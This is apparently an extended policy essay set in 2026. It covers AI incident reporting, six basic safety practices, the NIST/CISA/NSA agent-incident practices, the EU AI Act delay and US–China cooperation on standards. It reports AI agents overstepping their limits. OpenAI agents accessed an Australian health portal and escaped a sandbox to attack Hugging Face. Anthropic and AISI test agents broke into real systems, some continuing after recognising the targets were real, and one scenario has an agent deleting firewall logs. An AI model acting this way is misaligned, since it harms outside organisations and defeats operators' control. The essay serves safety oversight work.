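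A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of making its record, Australia would have known by 15 August at the latest, 26 days earlier than it did. A contact point with staff on duty might have saved most of the nine-day delay inside government. Neither would have affected the first 54 days, when nobody knew about the access. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay, but also said that investigators would examine why the government's own systems had missed the access.

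Contact between senior people did not take the place of a communication channel. Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the e-mail arrived, according to HeadTopics.

In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. One of them, as worded in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review creates no duty and sets no starting date, although some news reports described the recommendation as a new duty. Legislation is planned for 2027. The government did not publish the review's findings, so other countries that copy Australia's remedies cannot check the analysis behind them. The messages tabled later that month, after a senator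 asked for them, are more useful to anyone designing a reporting system.

### Why firms hold back reports

Companies fear that a report will reveal trade secrets, such as where their vehicles perform badly. Analysts usually don't need the software's design, only what happened and under what conditions. Removing the firm's name helps less in a country with only two or three robotaxi companies, where everyone can guess which one it was. Pooling reports from ten countries hides each firm better. But anonymity also keeps useful information from customers. The joint test of agents identified the models only by letters, so a business choosing an agent cannot tell which one passed fewer than a quarter of the tasks.

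Liability is probably the stronger deterrent to reporting, since a candid report can become evidence in court. In aviation, regulators waive the penalty for an honest mistake but keep it for crimes and accidents. Australia seems to be moving in a similar direction, since HeadTopics reports that companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties. Such protection should not cancel the claims of people who were hurt, or a firm could escape responsibility by filing a report. It also applies only in the country that grants it unless other countries agree to respect it. A company that reports a near miss in Japan may worry that an American lawyer will obtain the report, so countries that want to exchange reports would have to agree on how to handle this.

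OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to disclose intrusions by their agents, which they currently do at their own discretion, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. Such a duty could help honest companies, because it would also apply to their competitors, whereas a company that discloses voluntarily takes the bad publicity alone.

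Countries also disagree about what a near miss is. The OECD separates incidents, which cause harm, from hazards, which could plausibly do so, but people can differ over what is plausible. In the joint test, annotators looking at the same run sometimes reached opposite verdicts. They were unsure, for example, whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. Seah and colleagues recommend settling such cases before testing starts. For vehicles, countries could exchange measurements instead of labels. If every report gives the smallest distance to a pedestrian and the speed at that moment, each country can apply its own definition to the others' data.

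Small companies and laboratories may find this too expensive. Eurasia Review suggests common templates, shared testing facilities and narrow disclosure rules to reduce the burden. Requiring only a short form for near misses, and a full investigation only for serious events, would also help.

The hardest problem is that careful firms report more. A company that files 50 near misses looks worse than one that files none, although the second may not be looking for them. Missing reports can also cancel the benefit of pooling. If firms report only a fraction p of serious events, a record of n km with no reports supports a bound of 3/(p × n), not 3/n. When p is one-tenth, the ten countries with 20 million km between them can show only that the rate is below 1.5 per million km, the same bound that a single country with 2 million km could show if it caught every event.

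Regulators can reduce this bias by requiring reports of serious events, never ranking firms by how many near misses they report, and sending inspectors to compare a sample of logs with the reports. They can also look for the same events in records the firm does not control, such as police reports, insurance claims and the logs of websites that an agent visited. That last check failed in the Medicare case, where Services Australia had not noticed the access. The public knows about it only because OpenAI searched its own records and chose to disclose what it found.

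## Basic safety practices without waiting for advanced techniques

Sharing incident reports requires agreement between companies and governments, but an operator can restrict what its system can access, or keep the system's logs, without anyone else's agreement. The case for taking these measures immediately depends on how much harm they prevent, and several organisations published detailed accounts of failures in 2026 that help to assess this.

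### Six practices and what they need

In a hazard analysis, people who know a system work out how it could hurt someone, what would have to go wrong first, and what would prevent it. For an AI system, Saul (2026), who manages an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, recommends listing every account and key it uses, mapping where its data go, and writing down how it behaves as it starts to fail. The work takes staff time but no new science. It prevents accidents that anyone could have foreseen if somebody had asked. Staff have to repeat the analysis when the system changes, because the old answers may no longer be right.

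Operating limits confine a system to conditions in which its makers have evidence that it works. A driverless shuttle might run only in dry weather, below 30 km/h, on a mapped route. The operator needs a way to detect when conditions fall outside these limits, and a safe place for the shuttle to wait. Otherwise, a shuttle tested only on dry roads may keep driving on ice and slide through a crossing.

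In a scenario described by the Australian Signals Directorate, a patching agent deletes firewall logs. Restricting the agent's access would have prevented this, and ordinary software can enforce such restrictions from outside the model. The operator also needs an up-to-date list of the agent's permissions, which is hard to maintain when staff keep connecting new tools.

Investigators can use logs to help prevent repeat accidents, even though logs rarely prevent the first one. The operator has to store them where the system cannot alter them and keep them long enough for investigators to examine them. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, notes that Google took roughly four months to confirm that one of its models had breached three companies in May 2026. Companies typically keep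 logs for 90 days, so the evidence can be deleted before the victim learns of the breach.

A way to stop a system has to leave it in a safe state. A ship that cuts its engine in a storm may be in more danger than before. Agents can also be difficult to stop because they work through several tools and connected services, so isolating one computer may not be enough. Experts discussed this problem at a NIST workshop in May 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The operator also has to cancel the agent's passwords and keys. Operators need to rehearse the whole shutdown to find out whether it works and how long it takes.

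An incident plan specifies who can order a shutdown, whom to call, what evidence to keep and who decides on a restart. It needs named people with the authority to act and a monitored contact point. Without a monitored contact point, a warning can go unread, as OpenAI's message about Medicare did for 36 hours.

### What proof and inspection can show

All six practices limit the damage a learned system can do, but none shows that the system itself will behave well. Researchers hope to get that stronger assurance from mathematical proof and from inspecting a model's inner workings.

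Suppose a network f correctly labels a picture x₀ as a pedestrian. An engineer may be able to prove that it gives the same label to every picture x in which no pixel differs from x₀ by more than a small amount ε:

f(x) = pedestrian, for all x with max |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε

The proof covers far more pictures than anyone could test one by one. But if the pedestrian wears a different coat, many pixels change by much more than ε, and the proof no longer applies.

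The work of proof also grows quickly with the size of the network. In a common design, each unit either passes on its input or outputs zero, so n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. For 300 units, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Software can rule out most combinations in bulk, and in 2017 researchers mostly at Stanford University proved several properties of collision-avoidance networks of that size for aircraft. The models behind AI agents are far larger. In 2026, proof is more practical for the ordinary software around a model, such as the program that decides which addresses an agent may contact.

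Researchers look for patterns in a model's internal activity that accompany a concept, such as deception. They then strengthen or suppress a pattern and see whether the output changes. If it does, the pattern influences that output, but other important patterns may remain unfound. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers reported that their method of tracing a model's internal steps gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

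In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) investigated agents that had acted against real people during a test. In its *Incident Report* (2026), the institute says it cannot yet be certain when an agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. A reliable method for determining this would have been valuable to the institute. Investigators at Anthropic faced a similar question and relied partly on the reasoning the models wrote as they worked, which may not reflect what produced the behaviour.

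### Two test environments that were not closed

People who want basic practices applied at once argue that many failures happen because someone skipped a known precaution. A country or company can fix this without other countries' agreement, and people may be harmed while it waits for a better technique. In an essay on standards for advanced AI, O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung judged that several widely supported measures could become standards in the near future. They could only express hope for training and testing methods that would reliably align a system with human values.

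The claim that precautions are missing needs the most evidence. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning say AI laboratories have often not deployed safeguards on the models they use internally. That is a general impression. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes particular cases in detail.

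Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. It had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that provided the test environments. When the models came across real systems, they mostly treated them as part of the exercise.

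Anthropic names several precautions that could have prevented these incidents or made them less likely. Staff could have checked every route to the internet before the tests, watched the logs during them, and read the records more thoroughly afterwards. Stating clearly which systems were in scope would probably have helped too. None of these precautions needs research. Anthropic found six such runs among the 141,006 it reviewed. The earliest incidents dated from April, and about three months passed before anyone noticed them. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not detected the intrusions either.

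This strongly supports the argument, although Anthropic has an obvious reason to prefer blaming a wrongly connected machine over a badly behaved model. It describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and the runs contain some evidence of both. One older model continued its attack after recognising that the target was real. Another suspected at first that it was on the real internet, then concluded again that it was in a simulation. The newest of the three stopped when it found evidence that its target was real. A closed network would have prevented all three intrusions whatever the models believed, while better behaviour would only have ended them sooner.

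Anthropic later searched far more records and found a fourth case. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four happened in environments built by the same partner. Anthropic now requires its partners to meet certain conditions before they run unreleased models without safeguards. A problem with the partner's environments is a more likely explanation than separate faults in four models, and a company can address that kind of problem through an ordinary contract with its supplier.

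UK AISI, by contrast, had deliberately opened the internet connection and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do. It tested seven models in 122 runs and counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth. A different model took the other two in a single run.

The institute already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. It had judged open access acceptable for earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Some of the task instructions were also faulty, which led agents to conclude that no permitted solution existed. The faulty instructions can't fully explain why agents overstepped, because agents with correct instructions sometimes did so too.

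Other basic practices limited the damage. General security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July, up to three days after the behaviour began, and staff had stopped every run within an hour. The maintainer's review of the malicious code also helped, but the institute concedes that in several cases worse damage was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on human vigilance.

Both cases come from tests run without the safeguards that customers get, so neither shows how often missing precautions cause accidents in ordinary use. After almost any accident, it is also easy to name a precaution that would have stopped it. These two cases are persuasive because the people who left out the precautions were already familiar with them.

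### Ten practices from three American agencies

On 16 October 2026, NIST published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while organisations train and evaluate AI agents. It wrote them with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects government and military networks as well as gathering intelligence. The title refers to "super intelligence". According to ExecutiveGov, a recent executive order tells US agencies to use that term for all artificial intelligence, however capable.

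The agencies define a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and thereby compromises limits its operator had set. A control near miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident. The National Law Review (2026) explains that the AI system is the source of such an incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system is the target. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic and Microsoft had both told NIST that existing definitions did not fit an authorised agent that causes harm.

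The intended readers are organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA as singling out unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, which describes the July tests well. The practices fall into five stages:

| Stage | Practices | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1–2 | Minimum access; connections only to approved addresses; drills; a risk assessment that senior leaders accept before a run starts |
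| Detect | 3–4 | A defined boundary for each agent; monitoring at several levels; monitors that the agent cannot reach |
| Respond | 5–6 | Preserved evidence; automatic shutdown of affected runs; a pause for similar agents; cancelled credentials |
| Recover | 7 | Restart only after staff have confirmed that the controls work and would have caught the incident |
| Report | 8–10 | Notice to affected parties; legally required reports; voluntary reports of control incidents and near misses; publication where appropriate |

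Most of this is existing security practice. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) traces NIST's incident-response guidance back to 1991. NIST still plans to update its core guide for AI, and its workshop report warns that conventional response procedures "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The agencies issued the ten practices without waiting for that update.

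One recovery measure does depend on newer knowledge. If an incident happens during training, the agencies want developers to resume training in a way that neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect next time. Ordinary security staff can carry out the rest of the list, but this measure requires knowing what a model learns from being corrected, which is close to the problem that inspection methods cannot yet solve.

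AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* argued in September that the political remedies proposed after the summer's incidents, such as audits, evaluators placed inside laboratories and a legal duty of care, did not address how companies isolate their tests. The October list addresses this directly. The list is voluntary, but the National Law Review expects it to become a benchmark for deciding whether a company acted reasonably, which could give it some force in court.

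TechRadar's contributor objects that the list is written for the wrong people. By his count, four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October, and about half reached an outside party. None of the outside organisations was training or testing an agent at the time. The agencies tell AI companies to notify affected parties, but the list gives those parties little help with what to do next. Its definition also leaves out actions that an attacker causes by feeding an agent hidden instructions, which matter greatly to businesses that use agents.

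The contributor's company sells security services to such businesses, but the gap is real. Older advice fills part of it. In its cyber hygiene guidance, the NSA advises organisations to keep an inventory of their networks, require more than a password to log in, and install security updates, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026). Anthropic reports that its models used only basic techniques against the three organisations, which might well have stopped them with measures like these. An outside organisation still can't inspect the agent's logs, so it has to rely on its own until somebody tells it what happened.

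### Europe's decision to wait

The European Union postponed binding rules during the same summer. Its AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on high-risk systems, such as software for selecting job applicants and AI used as a safety component of a machine. The duties for listed uses such as recruitment will now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products will start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

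The legislators nearly missed the first deadline. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that a dispute over the list of regulated products delayed an agreement expected in late April. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) records that the European Parliament settled its position on 16 June and the Council, which represents the member governments, decided on 29 June. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the publication date as 24 July, with entry into force three days later. Companies therefore had less than a week of legal certainty about the delay before the original deadline.

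In its November 2025 proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the European Commission attributed the postponement to a lack of harmonised standards, missing guidance, and delays in appointing national authorities and the bodies that assess products. The European standards bodies had been due to deliver the standards in 2025. The Commission originally wanted the duties to start once standards and other support were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. This suggests that standards and guidance were major reasons for the postponement.

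Under the Act, authorities presume that a company following a harmonised standard complies with the duties the standard covers. A company can also comply by other means, but it must persuade an authority that its method is good enough, and risks a fine if it fails. Supporters of a delay thought this unfair. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause and complained of unclear and overlapping rules. The EU's data protection authorities warned in January 2026 that postponement could weaken the protection of fundamental rights. They asked legislators to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as those on transparency.

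Their suggestion of splitting the duties deserves more attention than an all-or-nothing choice. Some of the duties the EU postponed are basic practice, such as risk management, automatic logs, and human oversight that includes a way to interrupt the system. The Act requires companies to keep the logs for at least six months, twice the 90 days that TechRadar's contributor calls typical. Companies could have started on these duties without a finished standard. The requirement for an "appropriate" level of accuracy is harder to start on, because a firm has little idea what that means for recruitment software until somebody specifies how to measure it.

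It is too early to tell what harm the delay will cause, if any. The comparison with the American list is also somewhat unfair to the EU, because a duty backed by fines has to be clear enough to enforce, which takes longer than publishing voluntary advice. Many high-risk systems only make recommendations to people, so the case is relevant to autonomous systems mainly as an example of how legislators treat unfinished standards. The EU delayed the parts that needed no standard along with those that did.

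### When the basics are not enough

A list of precautions can make people feel safer than they are. Anthropic and its partner believed that the test machines were offline, which is presumably why nobody checked. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who said after the attack on Hugging Face that "very few people understand existing limitations of sandboxing", or isolating software in a closed environment. A safeguard that is listed but not in place may be worse than none if it persuades an operator to switch off another. The American agencies advise testing controls before a run and replaying an incident against the repaired controls, which is the right remedy but also the precaution that a busy company will be most tempted to skip.

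Capable systems also find gaps in working safeguards. OpenAI ran its agents in an isolated environment, but they escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and attacked Hugging Face. This is the clearest evidence that missing basic safeguards don't explain all the failures of 2026. The agencies tell operators to expect agents to find misconfigurations and vulnerabilities frequently.

The risk of failure grows with the number of runs. If a barrier has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in any one run, the chance of at least one failure over 141,006 runs, the number that Anthropic reviewed, is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^141,006, or about 76 per cent. Additional barriers reduce the risk, but by less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest, because an agent that gets past one barrier may exploit the same weakness in the next.

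Operators can't count on newer models to behave better, either. Anthropic cautiously noted that the newest of its three models responded best. But in September the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. Better assurance about the models themselves would be very valuable. Basic practices don't replace the research needed to get it, but they limit the damage a failure can do while that research continues.

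If every country writes its own list of safety practices, the lists may diverge. Japan AISI, the Japanese counterpart of the British institute, has published an incident framework that assesses systems by how well people can observe and contain them. The American agencies use five stages and their own definition of an incident. So far, both frameworks build on NIST's older incident guide, and a company that keeps thorough logs can probably satisfy both. Differing definitions are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to pool data. A country that counts actions triggered by an attacker's hidden instructions will record more incidents than the United States, even if its agents behave identically. Governments could avoid this fairly easily by agreeing on definitions while keeping their own lists.

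### Who should write the newest rules

In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (University of Oxford, 2025), Roberts and Ziosi propose dividing the work of writing standards. Standards bodies such as ISO would handle well-established ("trailing-edge") issues, while more agile organisations, such as industry consortia and AI safety institutes, would write detailed specifications for "leading-edge" ones. The standards bodies would partner with these organisations so that a general standard could rely on their specifications for technical detail.

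One study drew on interviews with 50 experts on AI standards. ISO takes 18 to 36 months to produce a standard, and one interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. OpenAI and some other leading developers were largely absent. The authors considered whether newer organisations should replace the established standards bodies, as happened with the internet. They concluded that the established bodies' reputation and certification schemes are worth keeping, because firms have less reason to cooperate on safety standards than on internet standards. They also rejected just speeding up the committees, because that would weaken the consensus that makes their standards credible and still leave them slower than the newer groups.

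This division works reasonably well for the practices in this section. Access control, log formats and incident vocabulary are mature enough for ISO, but methods for testing whether an agent stays within its task are not. A specialised institute can respond to new problems faster than a standards committee. The British institute published its account of the July incident a week after discovering it. But the same incident shows that a specialised institute can also misjudge the newest risks. Its methods would need outside review before other countries relied on them, and Roberts and Ziosi found that links between standards bodies and the institutes appeared weak.

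Their evidence also comes from one subject, fairness in language models. Countries disagree about what fairness requires, but few would dispute that a car should not drag a pedestrian, so consensus on safety may be easier to reach than the interviews imply. The UN's rules for driverless vehicles suggest that an established body can deal with a new technology if it does not prescribe methods. The level of detail may therefore be a better way to divide the work than the age of the issue. The proposal also lacks a rule for when to hand a subject over. One possibility is to wait until institutes in several countries have used a method and got consistent results.

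Cihon, whose 2019 report argued for early work on AI standards, later cautioned in a comment on the essay by O'Keefe and colleagues that standards have difficulty influencing the leading developers. He wrote that they are most useful for spreading those developers' practices to everyone else, which raises the minimum level of safety. By May 2026 he was working at the NIST centre that co-wrote the ten practices, and gave a talk on managing AI incidents (Raunak and Cihon 2026, *AI Incident Management*).

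His remark fits methods that the leading developers invent themselves, since a committee can hardly standardise a technique before it exists. It fits the failures at Anthropic and the British institute less well, because both are among the most expert organisations in the field and both had omitted precautions that security staff elsewhere would consider routine. They would have learned nothing new from a modest standard that required checking network connections before anyone runs an unreleased model without safeguards. But the standard would also have applied to Anthropic's contractor, and an auditor could have found the open connection before April.

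## Which countries should cooperate first

A government that wants to cooperate on safety standards could begin with countries whose laws and aims resemble its own, with its main rival, or with everyone at once. Kristina Fort's *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* compares these options for the most capable AI models. Its scope is narrower than autonomous systems in general, but it includes the models behind the AI agents that caused trouble in 2026.

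### Like-minded states, rivals or everyone

Fort rates each group on responsiveness, legitimacy and expertise. A responsive group can write a standard quickly and revise it as the technology changes. A standard has legitimacy if the countries and organisations it affects trust it, which usually requires that they helped write it. Expertise means having enough technical knowledge to write requirements that an inspector can check.

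| Starting group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Fort's example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded states | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for advanced models |
| United States and China | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents and recovering from them |
| All countries | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting models |

The like-minded group consists of the EU and the ten countries that signed the Seoul Declaration with it in May 2024: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Fort would have this group set standards for testing and measuring models and for managing risk inside companies. For example, governments might require a developer to withhold a model once it can break into a certain kind of network without help. The threshold they choose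 depends on how much risk they accept, and Fort expects these governments to accept similar amounts. A small group could also meet often enough to update the threshold as models improve.

That expectation looks weaker than it did in 2024. The United States did not join the 2025 joint test of AI agents by national institutes, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes President Donald Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". Without the United States, its largest AI developer, the group would lose much of the expertise that Fort credits it with. She also points out that most of the institutes would need a wider mandate and more staff before they could write standards.

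Fort recommends that the United States and China cooperate on process standards, such as plans for handling incidents. Two rivals can agree that a developer should preserve its logs and name someone with the authority to shut a system down, even if they disagree about which systems are too dangerous to release. She hopes such standards would create some trust and set a minimum level of safety in the countries with the leading companies. The other Seoul signatories could take part as mediators. But China might be reluctant to join a forum made up mostly of American partners, so bilateral talks could be quicker, though they would give other countries no say in standards that might well spread to them.

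ISO and IEC already run an AI standards committee for the widest group of countries. In August 2024 it had 39 participating members and 26 observers, including countries without an AI safety institute, such as Rwanda and the Philippines. Fort would have it standardize vocabulary and the technical interfaces that let systems work together, because both become more useful as more countries adopt them. The committee is slow and typically revises a standard only every five years. Its national delegations also depend on domestic experts, who often work for the companies concerned. Fort suggests that AI safety institutes advise the delegations so that industry is not their only source of technical knowledge.

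Her example for this group, interpretability, is a strange choice. She reports that NIST lists it among the subjects that need more basic research, and she rates the committee's expertise as low. A shared definition of an AI incident would suit the group better, since it requires wide agreement more than new science.

The UN's vehicle rules are a partial test of Fort's scheme, which assigns process standards to small groups of countries. In June 2026, the United States, China and dozens of other countries supported process duties for driverless vehicles. Preparation took about ten years, even with an established forum. This is consistent with Fort's view that large groups are slow, but it suggests that they can agree on more than vocabulary.

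### Why a veto matters more than size

Small groups are likely to agree sooner than large ones if any member can block a text and each member decides independently. If each member accepts a text with probability p, a group of n members agrees with probability pⁿ. When p is 0.95, 11 members agree 57 per cent of the time, and 39 members agree only 14 per cent of the time.

The smallest group of countries is not always the easiest one to start with. A country is less likely to accept a proposal from a rival than from a friend. If the probability of acceptance, p, is 0.7 for each of two rivals, they agree 49 per cent of the time, less often than the eleven friendly countries.

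The voting rule can matter more than the number of members or the probability p that each accepts the text. If adoption required only a two-thirds majority, 39 members would be practically certain to adopt the text at p = 0.95. These figures are invented, and real objections are not independent, because a large country that objects often brings its allies with it. Still, the example helps explain why majority voting lets the parties to the 1958 vehicle agreement keep adopting regulations. Outvoted countries may opt out, however, so some parties may not apply a regulation that has been adopted.

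### What a rival might gain from safety research

Many officials object to any cooperation with a rival. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) breaks this objection into separate risks.

Safety work can make a system more capable. For example, when developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers, it produces less harmful text but also becomes more useful. A government might worry that sharing such research will advance everyone's systems, including ones built to do harm. A country that is ahead might also worry that its rival will catch up.

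Research can also reveal secrets that have little to do with AI. To estimate how much damage an AI agent could do to a power grid, researchers need to know where the grid is weak, and no government wants to share that with a rival. Cooperation may also make sabotage easier, since a partner who helps write shared software could hide a backdoor in it.

The United States took a comparable risk in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both sides saw the benefit of preventing an accident, and that the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing secrets about the weapons. AI safety techniques are harder to separate from the systems they protect. For instance, a method of training a model to refuse dangerous requests is part of how the developer builds the model.

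However, much safety research is already public. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have written more papers with co-authors in China than in any other foreign country, although most American work in the field has no foreign co-author. Refusing official talks does not keep published methods from a rival. The objection is therefore strongest for unpublished work and for access to models and computers.

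### Four areas of research, from inspection to testing

Bucknall and colleagues assess these risks in four areas of research. They consider verification and protocols easier for rivals to cooperate on than shared infrastructure and evaluations, though they don't advise against cooperating on the latter two.

Verification here means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it, through methods that include mathematical proof and physical inspection. Checking a claim that both sides already know about reveals less than exploring a system freely. The Open Skies Treaty worked on a similar principle, letting countries fly over one another's territory only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The main risks are that inspectors might learn how a data centre protects itself and that hidden flaws in the tools might let a country fake compliance.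 One proposal is to develop the tools in public and pay people to find such flaws.

Protocols are written procedures and best practices. Rivals can limit them to what both already know, so cooperating on them need not reveal secrets or improve anybody's models. One candidate is a common definition of an AI incident, with rules on who should receive which information about it. Another is a joint review of the scientific evidence, such as the interim international report on AI safety that 30 countries, including the United States and China, supported in May 2024. The political danger is that countries and companies often use standards to favour their own industries. Bucknall and colleagues say that Chinese actors have used trade rules as cover for imposing self-serving standards on foreign companies in China, but regard such misuse as the exception.

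Shared infrastructure could include a joint computing centre where researchers from both countries run safety experiments. But the same computers could train a dangerous model, and a partner might tamper with them. Software for running tests, such as Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, is less of a problem because it probably reveals no national secrets. Bucknall and colleagues add that a country could more easily notice a rival's progress on a shared system, which somewhat reduces the risk that one side gains a hidden advantage.

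Evaluations are the most awkward area for cooperation because the best tests try to draw out everything a model can do. Researchers found that telling a language model to think step by step made it much better at many tasks. Sharing a technique like that with a rival shows it how to improve its models. Someone trying to build a dangerous system can also use a test of dangerous skills as a target. Tests for false or biased answers carry less risk, and tests in many languages benefit from foreign partners, as the national institutes found when they tested agents in nine languages.

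This analysis covers the risks of each area but not the benefits, and everyone who wrote it works at an institution in North America or Europe. Chinese officials might well object more to foreign inspectors in a data centre than to a joint test. Methods for verifying computing power are also at an early stage, so research on them could be safe for rivals but take years to become useful. Protocols look more promising to start on now, because much of the knowledge already exists.

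The failures of July 2026 support this. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute could have told Chinese testers to check every route to the internet before running an agent, without revealing anything about how their models work. Sharing the hacking tasks they used would have been much riskier.

### Five steps between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China began discussing AI at the highest level only in 2023. Their record since shows what rivals can agree on and how long agreement takes.

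| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping discuss AI at a summit near San Francisco |
| May 2024 | Officials hold a dialogue on AI in Geneva |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi agree that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | The governments announce plans for a protocol on best practices |
| September 2026 | They agree to set up a new dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents |

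The Geneva talks led to no common standard, but Bucknall and colleagues describe them as a first dialogue, with others planned. The nuclear accord followed six months later, though nobody outside the two governments can say whether the talks contributed to it.

That accord was probably easier to reach than a safety standard. Neither country wants a machine to start a nuclear war, and both could accept the principle without agreeing on a test or showing anyone their software. But without those measures, neither can easily check whether the other keeps to it.

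The next step on the list came 18 months later, in May 2026, when Trump's Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC (2026) that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices. He said the United States could hold such talks because "we are in the lead". A country in the lead can share more without falling behind and has a better chance of shaping the result. But it also has more to lose if cooperation helps its rival catch up, and the rival may suspect that the leader's rules will keep it behind. If Bessent's reasoning guides American policy, a shrinking lead could end the talks, which is a reason to settle the simple matters soon.

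Trump and Xi met again in Washington in September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, to meet by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House also said that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", but Chinese state media were still writing "artificial intelligence" two months later.

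Bessent described the agenda in a speech on 10 November. He expected the United States and China to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This goes further than Fort's proposal, which left testing standards to like-minded states. Sharing testing practices could also fall on either side of the distinction Bucknall and colleagues draw between protocols and evaluations. Officials would reveal little by comparing how long each country tests a model before release and who approves it, but the security objection would apply in full if they compared methods for bringing out a model's most dangerous abilities.

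### What November produced

The two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside a summit of Pacific economies. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) describes that meeting but mentions no separate session of the new dialogue. It is unclear whether officials held the round due by then.

Xi and Trump discussed AI when they met. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough, but said the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against safety risks and said that AI should always remain under human control. Trump spoke afterwards of "joint guardrails" without saying what they were.

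Bessent gave the most specific account the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that people should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". A drone that picks out and attacks a single vehicle without human approval would break the first rule but might satisfy the second, depending on what counts as major. VOA notes that the agreement does not appear in any written statement released after the talks, so there is no text to settle the question. Without one, the two countries' officers cannot build a drone to comply with the agreement, though it may still restrain the leaders themselves.

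Disputes over trade and technology could easily interrupt the work. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. The two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, when they could put the military understanding in writing.

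Bessent said that the agreement had nothing to do with competition. But in the same interview, according to Frudd (2026) in *Bessent*, he claimed that any AI attack comes from Chinese models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were OpenAI's. He may have meant only attacks that people order deliberately, but the distinction matters for a channel meant to warn about incidents. If American officials assume that the danger always comes from China, they will be slow to report incidents that begin in the United States.

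### What a warning would depend on

When the White House announced the channel, it did not say which incidents were serious enough to report or what each government would tell the other, and this had not changed by mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

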